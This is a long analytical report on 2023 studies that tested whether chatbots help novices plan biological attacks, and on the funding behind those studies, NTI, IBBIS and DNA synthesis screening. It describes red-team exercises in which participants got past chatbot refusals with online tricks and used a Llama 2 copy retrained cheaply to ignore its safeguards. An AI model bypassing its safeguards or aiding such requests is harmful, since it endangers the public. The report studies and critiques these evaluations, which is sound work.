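After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, biosecurity researchers began to ask whether a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and by the following summer US senators were hearing answers. Much of the early evidence came from two papers by a group at MIT and SecureBio, private tests by the AI company Anthropic, and an experiment at RAND. Open Philanthropy funded both SecureBio and RAND, and Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Critics soon argued that these financial ties were the reason for the warnings about AI and biological weapons.

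### An hour in an MIT classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise from an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. ("Dual-use" technology can be used for good or harm.) Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and co-founder of SecureBio, conceived the exercise. Students and instructors without graduate training in science formed three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour to try to get help from chatbots with starting a pandemic. They could choose from several chatbots, including GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

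The chatbots named four viruses that might cause a pandemic, pointed the groups to published laboratory methods and mentioned that some DNA companies do not screen their orders. Two groups got around occasional refusals with tricks that were easy to find online, and the third met no refusals.

Nobody tried the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show whether the chatbots added anything. Soice and colleagues did not discuss this limitation, but they called their work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments" and conceded that chatbots could not yet lead a non-expert all the way to a pandemic. But in the abstract, they predicted that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified".

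They recommended that outside experts test any model larger than GPT-3 before its public release, that developers remove the most dangerous papers from training data, and that companies screen all synthetic DNA. Esvelt had a stake in the screening proposal because he also belonged to the SecureDNA Foundation, a Swiss organization that promotes screening software, though the idea of screening was far older than the foundation.

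The paper's acknowledgements thank the class and name no funder. Two of the five authors, Emily Soice and Esvelt, listed SecureBio as an affiliation, and Good Ventures paid SecureBio about $1.4 million in the year to June 2023. A classroom exercise costs almost nothing, so if any of that money supported the paper, it probably paid for staff time.

### Llama 2 with and without its safeguards

Esvelt and Soice published a second paper with other colleagues in October 2023, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). It is about models with public weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model privately and alter it. The team recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, and asked them to pose as bioterrorists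 who were open about their aims.

The participants put their questions to two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. One version had Meta's safeguards, and other developers had trained the second to ignore them. That extra training cost about $200, while Meta had spent an estimated $5 million on training the original. The questions were openly malicious because the researchers assumed that a future model with good safeguards would refuse such requests. The ordinary version could therefore represent that future model, and the altered version could represent what people would make of it once they had the weights.

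The ordinary version almost always refused, while the altered one almost always tried to help. All but one participant found the altered version much more useful. Participants had one to three hours, and none gathered everything on the researchers' private checklist of what an attacker would need to know, though one came very close.

This design convincingly tested how much Meta's safeguards mattered and how cheaply someone could remove them. It did not test whether the altered model was more useful than the internet, because no group worked with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues addressed this objection in the paper. They claimed only that a model which explains and summarises makes a project look easier, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy, not that the model had revealed secrets. They wanted developers who release weights to be liable for any later catastrophe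 and to carry insurance against it.

Here the funder is certain, because the acknowledgements include the sentence "Funding was provided by Open Philanthropy."

### Anthropic's private tests

Anthropic had its models red-teamed with the help of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Gryphon's specialists played the attacker, spending more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of the models. Anthropic published its conclusions but not its data. *Propaganda or Science*, a critical essay from around the start of November 2023, quotes the main passages.

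Anthropic's staff had found that models could sometimes give accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas they studied. They thought a model without safeguards could already help an attacker more than the internet alone. They judged the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that the danger could become real within two or three years. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a Senate subcommittee the same forecast on 25 July 2023.

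It is unknown whether Anthropic used a control group for the comparison with the internet or relied on the specialists' judgement. The company presumably paid Gryphon for the work under contract, and there is no sign of a grant. But the tests were indirectly connected to Open Philanthropy's main donor, Moskovitz, who was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

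### RAND's experiment

RAND's researchers published an interim report in October 2023. They found that chatbots could produce worrying text, but left its practical effect to later research. Their final report, published in January 2024, is by far the strongest of the four studies because it had a control group of teams with only the internet.

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest divided 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon, into 15 teams of three. The main experiment used twelve of these teams and four fictional attackers, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. For each attacker, one team planned an attack using only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed chatbots. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

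Four specialists then marked the plans' biology and another four marked their operations, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of the two marks (the square root of their product), so a low mark for biology pulled the score down even when the operations were good. A plan marked 3 for both scored 3, while a plan marked 5 for operations and 1 for biology scored about 2.2.

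Plans made with a chatbot scored slightly worse than plans made with the internet alone, averaging 3.30 against 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 64 per cent of the time. No plan in the experiment was satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the chatbots of summer 2023.

That conclusion needs care because the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one point. To detect one as small as 0.22, it would have needed ten times as many teams. The choice of people also mattered more than the chatbot did. One of the three extra teams produced the best plan. Its members were experts at tricking chatbots, but they did well mainly by reading scientific papers. The other two extra teams knew little about either biology or chatbots, and the main worry in the MIT papers was people like them.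 Both teams had a chatbot, and they finished last and third from last. No equally inexperienced team worked without one, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbots helped these two.

The safeguards also make the result harder to interpret. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google, and RAND did not test a model with its safeguards removed. A chatbot without safeguards could still help a beginner even though one with them may be of little use to a fairly skilled team, so RAND's finding and Gopal's are compatible.

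Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, questioned how much statistical significance should matter in such experiments. OpenAI had run a similar one and also reported no significant effect, but its result would have been significant without a correction its researchers applied.

The acknowledgements in the RAND report list no donors. They thank AI companies for secure access to their models, a form of in-kind support, and Jason Matheny, RAND's president, for emphasising the importance of research on AI and biological risks.

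| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result | Stated funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT classroom exercise | Three groups of three or four non-scientists | None | Chatbots gave relevant information within an hour | None in the acknowledgements |
| Llama 2 test | 17 people with varied training | The same model with safeguards | Altered model helped far more, but nobody completed the task | Open Philanthropy |
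| Anthropic and Gryphon Scientific | Specialists, for over 150 hours | Not published | Small effect, growing fast | None named, probably Anthropic |
| RAND experiment | 45 researchers in 15 teams | Internet alone | No significant difference | None in the acknowledgements |

### The gift to RAND

Open Philanthropy's gift for Matheny to spend at his discretion, which he assigned to biosecurity, is the most likely source of funding for RAND's experiment, though this is an inference. Open Philanthropy said the gift was for research into the best ways to improve biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and for training people to work in the field. That description does not mention AI, and it could cover a study of vaccines as well as a study of chatbots and biological attacks.

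The gift was $14 million according to Open Philanthropy's notice, but about $17 million according to a later listing. The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy later added about $3 million to the gift, as it seems to have done with its 2019 grant to Johns Hopkins. That is a guess, and $14 million is the safer figure.

Critics at the time mostly cited other funding. In *When Silicon Valley's AI Warriors Came to Washington* (Politico, 30 December 2023), Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for AI and biosecurity that year. Senator Ted Cruz put the 2023 total at $16 million, but he was counting two grants for work on AI and emerging technology, so the biosecurity gift was probably additional. If anything, the critics' figures were too low, since Good Ventures' tax return shows about $26.7 million paid to RAND in the year to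 June 2023 alone.

Open Philanthropy had backed Matheny before. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which according to the Washington Examiner received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. He then held senior technology posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Giving him $14 million to spend as he saw fit mostly meant trusting his judgement, which Open Philanthropy had had years to assess.

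### RAND and the executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in writing it. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the story in a hostile letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged a few days before the signing that RAND was helping the White House with the order. Politico then reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and some colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which covers the safety and security of AI. Jeff Alstott, who ran RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, had made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, and Cruz found all six in the order. Alstott also oversaw the group of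 projects that included the red-team experiment.

RAND described a smaller role, with a spokesperson saying it had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions. RAND has since denied that Matheny himself had any role in crafting the order. These accounts differ more in degree than in substance, since a recommendation can easily include draft text. It seems safe to say that RAND staff helped write section 4. The overlap with Alstott's testimony is weaker evidence, because officials were already working on the order by then and other people had also advocated several of the ideas.

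Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz did have a stake in Anthropic, though, and Matheny had been one of the five members of the trust that oversees the company. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

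Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also addressed synthesis screening, through research funding instead of a direct legal duty on DNA companies. The White House science office was to write a screening framework, and federal agencies that fund biological research would then require grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it. A company could still refuse to screen, but it would lose a large group of customers. The science office published its framework in April 2024.

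President Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that he replaced it three days later with one that called for an AI action plan within 180 days. The revocation did not cancel the screening framework. In May 2025 Trump signed a separate order on the safety of biological research, which required the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The action plan, released in July, also called for institutions with federal research money to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The administration opposed most of Biden's order but kept this part of the policy, which is evidence against the view that it was only a favour to one donor's network.

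Of the four studies, only the classroom exercise and Anthropic's warnings were public early enough to have had much influence on the text. Gopal and colleagues published in the same month as the signing, and RAND's full results came three months after it.

### "Propaganda or Science"

The most detailed attack on this research was the pseudonymous essay *Propaganda or Science*. It started with a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release with open weights. The essay traced every citation about biological risk in that paper to see what evidence supported the claims.

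The author judges that evidence by two principles. The first is that a chatbot adds to the danger only if people cannot easily get the same information elsewhere. The second is that the added danger depends on how much a lack of knowledge holds attackers back. If missing knowledge accounts for only a thousandth of the difficulty of making a weapon, and laboratory work for the rest, even a chatbot that taught perfectly would hardly matter. The author compares this with the atomic bomb, where the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, not understanding the physics.

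The citations did badly by these standards. Some led to background material, and others to Anthropic's summary of data that nobody outside the company could check. Most of the rest led back to the MIT classroom exercise, which had no comparison group. Other policy groups were citing it too, which made one afternoon's class look like a body of research. The author thought the Llama 2 paper repeated the mistake. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made the same objection to a study by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding, telling Politico that its findings were "stuff that you can literally Google".

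According to the essay, Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, half a million dollars to Helena, a think tank that had issued a statement on AI and biosecurity, and $77,000 to the person who wrote another of the cited papers. It had also given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, which had also cited the exercise. The essay's author offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have paid for honest research that lacked control groups through an oversight, and policy writers might then have overstated the results. Or it might have wanted research that looked scientific enough to cite in support of a policy it already favoured. The author said the truth could lie somewhere between the two.

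Several of the people criticised replied in the discussion under the essay. One person who co-wrote the Llama 2 paper agreed that, without a group using only Google, the paper could not show that existing open models made bioterrorism much easier for non-experts, but maintained that its main claim had always been about more capable future models. Someone who co-wrote the policy paper also accepted much of the criticism of the biological evidence. Other readers pointed out that the policy paper had not proposed banning any existing model and had stated this in a footnote.

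A SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy paid for the work, argued in its defence that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they think too dangerous to publish, such as a realistic route to a particular virus, so outsiders who see only the published part will find the case thin. This defence is harder to assess. The essay's author answered that anyone who wants new laws based on secret information must be beyond reproach in their reasoning and funding. There are good reasons to keep such details private, but secrecy also makes bad arguments harder to spot, and the study could have included a control group without revealing anything dangerous.

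Alexander Berger replied for Open Philanthropy in a statement to Politico, writing that data about possible catastrophes "is inherently limited because they haven't happened yet", and that this did not make the concerns unfounded. He acknowledged real disagreement among experts and said that Open Philanthropy did not want to hide it. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands proof of a future disaster, but it does not explain why studies of existing chatbots had not compared them with a search engine, which would have been easy to do.

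### Payment, influence and error

People who make these arguments tend to conflate the claims that Open Philanthropy paid for the research, that it shaped the findings, and that the findings were wrong. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

Open Philanthropy clearly paid for the Llama 2 paper. It likely paid for the classroom exercise only in the loose sense that it funded SecureBio, which employed some of the authors. RAND received a great deal of money from Open Philanthropy, but the public description of the biosecurity gift does not link that gift to the red-team experiment. Anthropic probably paid for its own tests, and its connection to Open Philanthropy is Moskovitz's investment in the company.

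There is much less evidence for the claim of influence. None of these critics produced a document in which Open Philanthropy asked for a particular result. RAND's finding also counts against the claim. RAND had received more of Open Philanthropy's money than any of the others, yet its researchers reported that chatbots gave attackers no measurable help, at a time when a frightening result would have been most useful to people who wanted regulation. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and a researcher there had written the paper that the hostile essay cites to show that knowledge is not the main obstacle.

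The critics' best testimony comes from Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher who told Politico that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed staff to work on global catastrophic biological risks in order to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale threats predated the grants, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to work on existential risks. That denial is narrower than the accusation, because a catastrophe can fall well short of ending humanity. Still, Connell, like Filippa Lentzos in 2019, described pressure over what to study, not what to conclude. Other researchers made the same complaint to *DC vs. Silicon Valley* but would not give their names for fear of losing funding. That is some evidence of the donor's power, though nobody can check their accounts.

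A donor can also influence a field by choosing whom to fund. Esvelt had warned in a 2022 paper that thousands of people might soon be able to release new pandemics, so he didn't need to be paid to hold that view. The Washington Examiner makes a similar point about Matheny, that donors often support people who already agree with them. But when one funder supports the scientist who raises an alarm, the think tank that cites him and the campaigners who cite the think tank, readers may mistake one line of reasoning for several. This is the best-supported part of the essay's complaint, and it would hold even if everyone involved were sincere.

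The MIT papers gave no good reason to think that the chatbots of 2023 were more dangerous than a search engine, and RAND's experiment suggests that any advantage for fairly skilled planners was at most modest. But those who raised the alarm have predicted later developments better than their critics. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. RAND published their paper about two years after Amodei predicted danger within two or three years. By August 2026 RAND was proposing nine strategies against AI-enabled biological attacks, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). SecureBio and others have since built harder tests of what models know.

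The experiments that people cited for the forecast are still flawed, even if the forecast was correct. The essay's point about laboratory work also remains unsettled, since no participant in the 2023 studies had to make anything. Mouton and colleagues noted that one database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years included only 36 with biological weapons, with a median death toll of zero. Some of the later evidence also comes from RAND, so anyone who distrusted the 2023 studies because of their funding has the same reason to want independent confirmation of it.

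## NTI and the launch of IBBIS, 2018 to 2026

The MIT researchers who tested chatbots in 2023 wanted companies to screen every order for synthetic DNA. By then NTI had spent about four years developing a free screening tool and was setting up a separate organisation, IBBIS, to take over the work. Open Philanthropy was the largest known donor to NTI's biological programme throughout, but the initial funding for IBBIS came through Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving.

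### Eight awards from Open Philanthropy

In January 2018, NTI announced that two new grants would let it greatly expand its biological work. Open Philanthropy was giving $6 million over three years, and the Gates Foundation was giving $250,000.

Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* divides the $6 million into about $2.1 million for staff, $2.65 million for direct project costs, $500,000 for overheads and $750,000 for ideas NTI had not yet developed. The plans included work in China, international norms for research that people could misuse, and new ways to detect outbreaks. Jaime Yassif, the programme officer who investigated the grant, had particular confidence in Elizabeth Cameron, a former White House official who had recently joined NTI to run the programme. Open Philanthropy did not expect NTI to focus on global catastrophes as much as it did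 itself, and predicted only "a moderate level of engagement" with them.

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3,556,773 for the Global Health Security Index, a scorecard of how well at least 194 countries could prevent, detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks. NTI modelled it on its existing index of nuclear materials security and worked on it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, another Open Philanthropy grantee, and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. According to NTI, the Robertson Foundation, set up by the investor Julian Robertson, had helped pay for the planning stage. The Index measured ordinary preparedness as well as readiness for the worst cases, so it was an exception to the narrow focus that Lentzos complained about.

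| Date of award | Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Planning the Index | $476,859 | first phase |
| October 2017 | Biosecurity programme | $6,000,000 | three years |
| July 2018 | Creating the Index | $3,556,773 | two years |
| November 2018 | Global catastrophic biological risks | $1,904,942 | three years |
| February 2020 | Biosecurity programme | $8,000,000 | three years |
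| May 2020 | COVID-19 work | $500,000 | not stated |
| December 2021 | Global catastrophic biological risks | $1,250,000 | two years |
| 2023 | Global catastrophic biological risks, including gene synthesis | $7,831,500 | three years |

These awards add up to about $29.5 million. The amount of the largest, from February 2020, is uncertain because Good Ventures lists it as $7,000,045 and Open Philanthropy lists it as $8,000,000. Both entries note that the amount changed in August 2020 and January 2021, so an overlooked update probably doesn't explain the difference. Another donor may have paid the other $999,955.

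The relationship continued after Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) thanks Coefficient Giving as one of four named donors, though the 2023 award was due to end in 2026.

### How much of the programme this paid for

Three of these awards overlapped in 2019 and together averaged about $4.4 million a year. Some of the Index money presumably went to NTI's partners. NTI probably had few other funders for its general running costs. Open Philanthropy had judged in 2017 that others might pay for particular biological projects but would probably not give the programme substantial general support.

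The comparison is rougher for later years because ProPublica's figure for NTI's spending, $26.1 million in 2024, covers the whole organisation, which does more nuclear than biological work. The 2023 award averages $2.6 million a year, which is a tenth of that total but must have been a larger share of the biological programme's budget. If biology took a quarter of NTI's budget, the award would have covered about 40 per cent of the programme, and if biology took a third, about 30 per cent. Both fractions are guesses, used only for illustration.

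NTI's other large donors did little to reduce this dependence. The three biggest recent gifts listed in Grantable's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* came from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, the Sherwood Foundation and Carnegie, and paid for nuclear security research, a publicity campaign around the film *Oppenheimer* and NTI's nuclear programme. NTI had no contract income in 2024, so it relied on gifts and investment returns.

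NTI spent $6.4 million more than its income in 2024. The deficit was probably less serious than it looks, because NTI likely recorded the whole $7.8 million award as income in 2023 and was still spending it in 2024. It ended 2024 with net assets of $76.4 million, which gave it some protection against losing a donor that a young organisation such as IBBIS would not have had.

### Who proposed IBBIS and who paid for it

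Margaret Hamburg, Jaime Yassif, Hayley Severance and Alta Charo, all connected with NTI, made the public proposal in the journal *Science & Diplomacy*. They argued that the world needed a new body to guard against the accidental or deliberate misuse of biology, according to NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience*. Hamburg, a physician and former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, had joined NTI's board in time for the 2018 expansion. Charo had held a fellowship at NTI, and Yassif had come from Open Philanthropy.

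NTI's *2024 Impact Report* dates the creation of IBBIS to 2022, when it was still part of NTI's biological programme. Work on its screening tool had begun earlier, as NTI released the tool in 2024 after five years of development. NTI presented the plan for IBBIS to a G7 working group in Berlin and discussed it at the Munich Security Conference in 2023. NTI had launched organisations this way before. In 2008, nine years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to NTI, it set up the World Institute for Nuclear Security, which later became independent.

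Open Philanthropy probably paid for much of the work on IBBIS inside NTI, though IBBIS isn't named in any of its notices of awards to NTI. Its 2020 and 2021 awards were both running in 2022. Open Philanthropy said its 2023 award was for several purposes, including "efforts to safeguard gene synthesis globally", which fairly describes IBBIS's original aim. NTI could also have used its own reserves or small gifts, and there is no public breakdown of the cost.

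Yang writes in *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants* that NTI approached Founders Pledge in 2023 with the idea of a new independent organisation, and that Founders Pledge gave $3 million in starting money.

Founders Pledge has not said publicly who provided the $3 million for IBBIS. It runs its own fund for global catastrophic risks, but many of the grants it lists are gifts that its members make on its advice. According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*, the fund had granted $3,573,260 in total by the end of 2025, including $1,676,315 that year to ten groups, none of them IBBIS. The fund had therefore granted less than $1.9 million in all earlier years, so at least $1.1 million of the money for IBBIS, and possibly all of it, came from elsewhere, most likely from individual members.

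Founders Pledge gave IBBIS a second source of money, but it also had ties to Open Philanthropy, which had given it at least $5 million by 2023 or soon after, mostly as general support. That money helped to run Founders Pledge, and there is no sign that Founders Pledge passed it on to IBBIS. The two funders also consulted each other, and Founders Pledge's advisers learned partly from Open Philanthropy. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy reviewed *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, the guide that set out Founders Pledge's thinking on the subject, as did an officer of a third donor, Effective Giving.

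### The terms of independence

IBBIS launched as an independent Swiss foundation in February 2024, during the Munich Security Conference. Ravelo (2024), in *New firm to fight biosecurity threats*, reported that the foundation's first project was to offer a free tool for screening DNA orders and customers.

IBBIS's executive director, Piers Millett, had been deputy head of the small United Nations office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention and a vice president of iGEM, an international competition in synthetic biology. He also co-wrote the 2017 paper about existential risk and biosecurity with Snyder-Beattie.

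Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* recommended that donors give IBBIS unrestricted money to cover its first three years. These were generous terms for a new group, because IBBIS could change its plans without asking permission. But there was little need for restrictions, because Founders Pledge had already interviewed experts and policymakers and satisfied itself that IBBIS would work on "the most extreme kinds of biological risks". It also cited Millett's paper with Snyder-Beattie as evidence of his standing in the field.

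Three years from the launch would end in early 2027. It is hard to track how fast IBBIS has spent the money because Swiss foundations report to a state supervisor but, unlike American charities, do not have to publish their accounts.

In 2026 a consortium that IBBIS hosts asked for donations on Manifund, a website where donors can back projects directly. The appeal, *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)*, explains that the consortium turns lists of dangerous organisms into instructions about particular DNA sequences. Export rules may name a virus, for example, but a screening program has to distinguish the dangerous stretches of its genome from those that also occur in harmless relatives. The consortium had classified over 1.1 million sequences, and its members could test their own screening software against the results.

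The consortium had three sources of money in 2026. Founders Pledge supported it through its core funding for IBBIS. Sentinel Bio, a newer biosecurity fund, made a grant that matched members' fees. Members paid over $100,000 a year, though advisory members pay nothing. The members include the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which is the DNA companies' trade body; all the major makers of screening tools; and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

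The fees are the clearest example of company money in IBBIS's finances. Companies that pay them help fund standards that regulators may later use to judge those companies, but the consortium also has more than 40 scientific and policy advisers who do not pay. The consortium has briefed officials in the United States, Britain, Canada and the European Union, but there is no sign that any government funds it.

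The fees would not keep the consortium going at its current pace. It had money until the end of 2026 and was asking for $539,800 to prepare its standards by the middle of 2027, in time for expected screening laws. Preparing them more slowly would cost $305,500, and $162,500 would keep some work going for another year.

IBBIS staff made a separate appeal to get more companies outside the United States and the European Union to use the screening tool. DNA companies in the United States, the European Union and China had already adopted it, according to Manifund's *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*. Four people worked on the tool, some of them part-time, but nobody worked full-time on persuading companies to adopt it, which is a serious gap because the tool offers no protection until companies use it.

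### Whose money Sentinel Bio distributes

Sentinel Bio describes its donors only as philanthropists from Asia, Europe and North America. It pools their gifts and says the donors have no influence over its research or grants. Claire Qureshi, its chief executive and co-founder, previously worked on international partnerships at the vaccine maker Novavax.

Its first tax return, covering mid-May to December 2024, shows contributions of $10,582,992. The public copy omits large donors' names, but its figures limit how many there could have been. Siviq, a website that republishes American tax filings, includes the figures for a test of whether a charity has broad public support.

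In this test, a private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 per cent of the charity's total, which for Sentinel was about $212,000. Gifts above that limit came to $8,842,515, or 84 per cent of all contributions. The remaining $1,740,477 counted as public support. Every donor over the limit must have added $212,000 to that second figure, and $1,740,477 has room for only eight such amounts. So at most eight private donors gave Sentinel most of its money, and there could have been just one. (Gifts from governments and other public charities count in full, so they fall within the smaller sum.)

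These are few donors for a fund that describes itself as a pool. They may well leave decisions to Sentinel's staff, but with so few of them, the fund has to keep them willing to give again. Public records are likely to identify a donor only if it is an American foundation.

Sentinel spent little at first, making about $1.1 million in grants in 2024 and ending the year with $9.1 million. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium received $330,000 to test DNA screening systems for weaknesses, and the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, received $307,258 for work on AI and biology. Another $150,000 paid for advocacy on rules for synthetic DNA. Sentinel's 2024 tax return shows no grants to NTI or IBBIS and no foreign grants, so its support for the consortium in Geneva probably began later.

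The tax return also leaves out grants that other donors pay directly on Sentinel's advice. According to a notice summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*, Sentinel advised an unnamed outside donor to give $1,076,000 to the Johns Hopkins centre. That is nearly as much as Sentinel paid out from its own account in 2024.

### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI's main project on AI is the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings together biologists, AI researchers, company staff and officials. It held its first meetings in April and December 2024, with participants from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several countries, including China, India and Nigeria. They worked on a shared account of the risks and a research agenda.

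In June 2025 the forum published a statement in which more than 35 experts asked governments, companies, scientists and funders to put safeguards on AI tools for biology. The signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. NTI brought the statement to talks on the Biological Weapons Convention that August. According to NTI, the forum has since set up a working group to improve capability evaluations, and NTI runs the group with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and with technical help from SecureBio.

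NTI calls the forum a leading international platform. So far the forum has produced agreement and advice. These may matter a good deal when the people agreeing work for rival companies and governments, but nobody has shown that a company or government changed its rules because of the forum. The working group could have more direct effects if AI companies adopt its methods.

NTI has not linked the forum to a particular grant. Open Philanthropy is the most likely funder, because its 2023 award was running when the forum began and was broad enough to cover it. However, none of the eight award notices mentions AI. Carnegie, the Gates Foundation, the Peterson Foundation, Ploughshares and Giving What We Can, all of which NTI thanks in its report for 2024, could also have contributed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part in the forum, but that does not show that they funded it.

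At the Munich conference in 2025, the same NTI programme led senior officials and technical experts through a fictional case in which extremists used AI to engineer a pandemic virus. The participants judged such misuse a plausible near-term risk. The programme has also been working with Lattice Automation, a software company, on a way for DNA companies to trace the origins of new biological designs, which would help them screen sequences that match nothing in nature.

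The programme has also returned to China, which was an aim of the 2017 grant. In 2025 its staff led the first in-person American delegation since 2018 to a biosecurity dialogue with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. In a joint statement, the two sides called for mandatory synthesis screening, among other measures. The statement did not commit either government, but few American nonprofits could have obtained it.

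### People who moved between donors and grantees

Yassif's move to NTI is the best documented. She investigated the $6 million grant of 2017 and the Index award of July 2018, which totaled about $9.6 million. In November 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,904,942 for NTI, and NTI hired her as a senior fellow. NTI announced the grant and her hiring together and said she would carry out projects funded by the grant, including strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention and reducing biological threats from "powerful actors".

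Open Philanthropy lists Yassif's colleague Claire Zabel, not Yassif, as the investigator for that last grant. This was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't cover the award made four months earlier, in July. Yassif's assessment of NTI for that award involved a conflict of interest only if she was already discussing a job there, and neither organisation's announcement says when those talks began. She later led NTI's biological programme as a vice president and was a senior adviser by 2026.

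In 2026 Tessa Alexanian, one of the three moderators of the IBBIS consortium, was moving to Sentinel Bio, which helps to fund the consortium. The consortium disclosed this in its appeal to other donors. The appeal also cited a DNA screening strategy that Sentinel had written with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and that named the consortium as a key organisation.

Janika Schmitt, a programme officer at Sentinel, was previously a fellow at both the Institute for Progress and the Johns Hopkins centre, according to MATS's *Janika Schmitt*. Founders Pledge's fund gave the institute $150,000 in 2025 for a government placement on AI and biosecurity.

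The innocent explanation is that very few people know this subject. A donor judging a proposal about sequences of concern needs somebody like Alexanian, who has spent years defining them. NTI needed somebody who understood both pathogens and policy, and Yassif had spent her time at Open Philanthropy studying which organisations in the field did good work. If donors refused to hire from grantees, people who knew less would decide on the grants.

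However, people who move between donors and grantees can bring influence as well as expertise. A former grantmaker who joins a grantee knows what her old colleagues look for and may share their priorities, in which case the donor gets a grantee that agrees with it without having to ask. When a grantee's employee joins a donor, she may judge her former colleagues' applications more kindly than a stranger's. Other applicants will also notice who gets hired and funded.

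NTI's priorities moved towards those of its main donor, Open Philanthropy, which is some evidence of the donor's influence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy expected NTI to show only moderate interest in global catastrophes. By 2021 it was funding NTI specifically to reduce global catastrophic biological risks. In its tax filing for 2023, recorded in Impala's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, NTI said its biological programme aimed to prevent misuse that could lead to "a global catastrophe". A former Open Philanthropy employee was helping to run the programme during this shift.

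But the same change could have happened without her. The grants paid for work on catastrophes, Covid made people think harder about pandemics, and NTI, which was founded to prevent nuclear war, had always been concerned with mass death. Hamburg and Charo, who proposed IBBIS with Yassif, had made their careers well outside Open Philanthropy's circle. Yassif most likely brought NTI both expertise and some of her former employer's priorities. It is too early to tell for Alexanian, and much will depend on whether Sentinel keeps her out of decisions about IBBIS.

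### The Bio Funders Compact

In June 2024 NTI began asking funders to accept biosecurity rules for the life science research they fund. It launched the Bio Funders Compact at a conference in Sydney with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine development. The other founding signatories were the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, but not Open Philanthropy. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* described Sentinel Bio as "launching soon".

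Signatories promise to review a project's biosecurity risks before funding it and to assess the project again afterwards. They also promise to share what they learn and to provide staff and money for the reviews. In December 2025 NTI published guidance on doing this in three steps. A funder first screens all proposals quickly for signs of raised risk, then looks closely at those that involve organisms or methods capable of large-scale harm, and finally requires practical measures to reduce the risks it finds.

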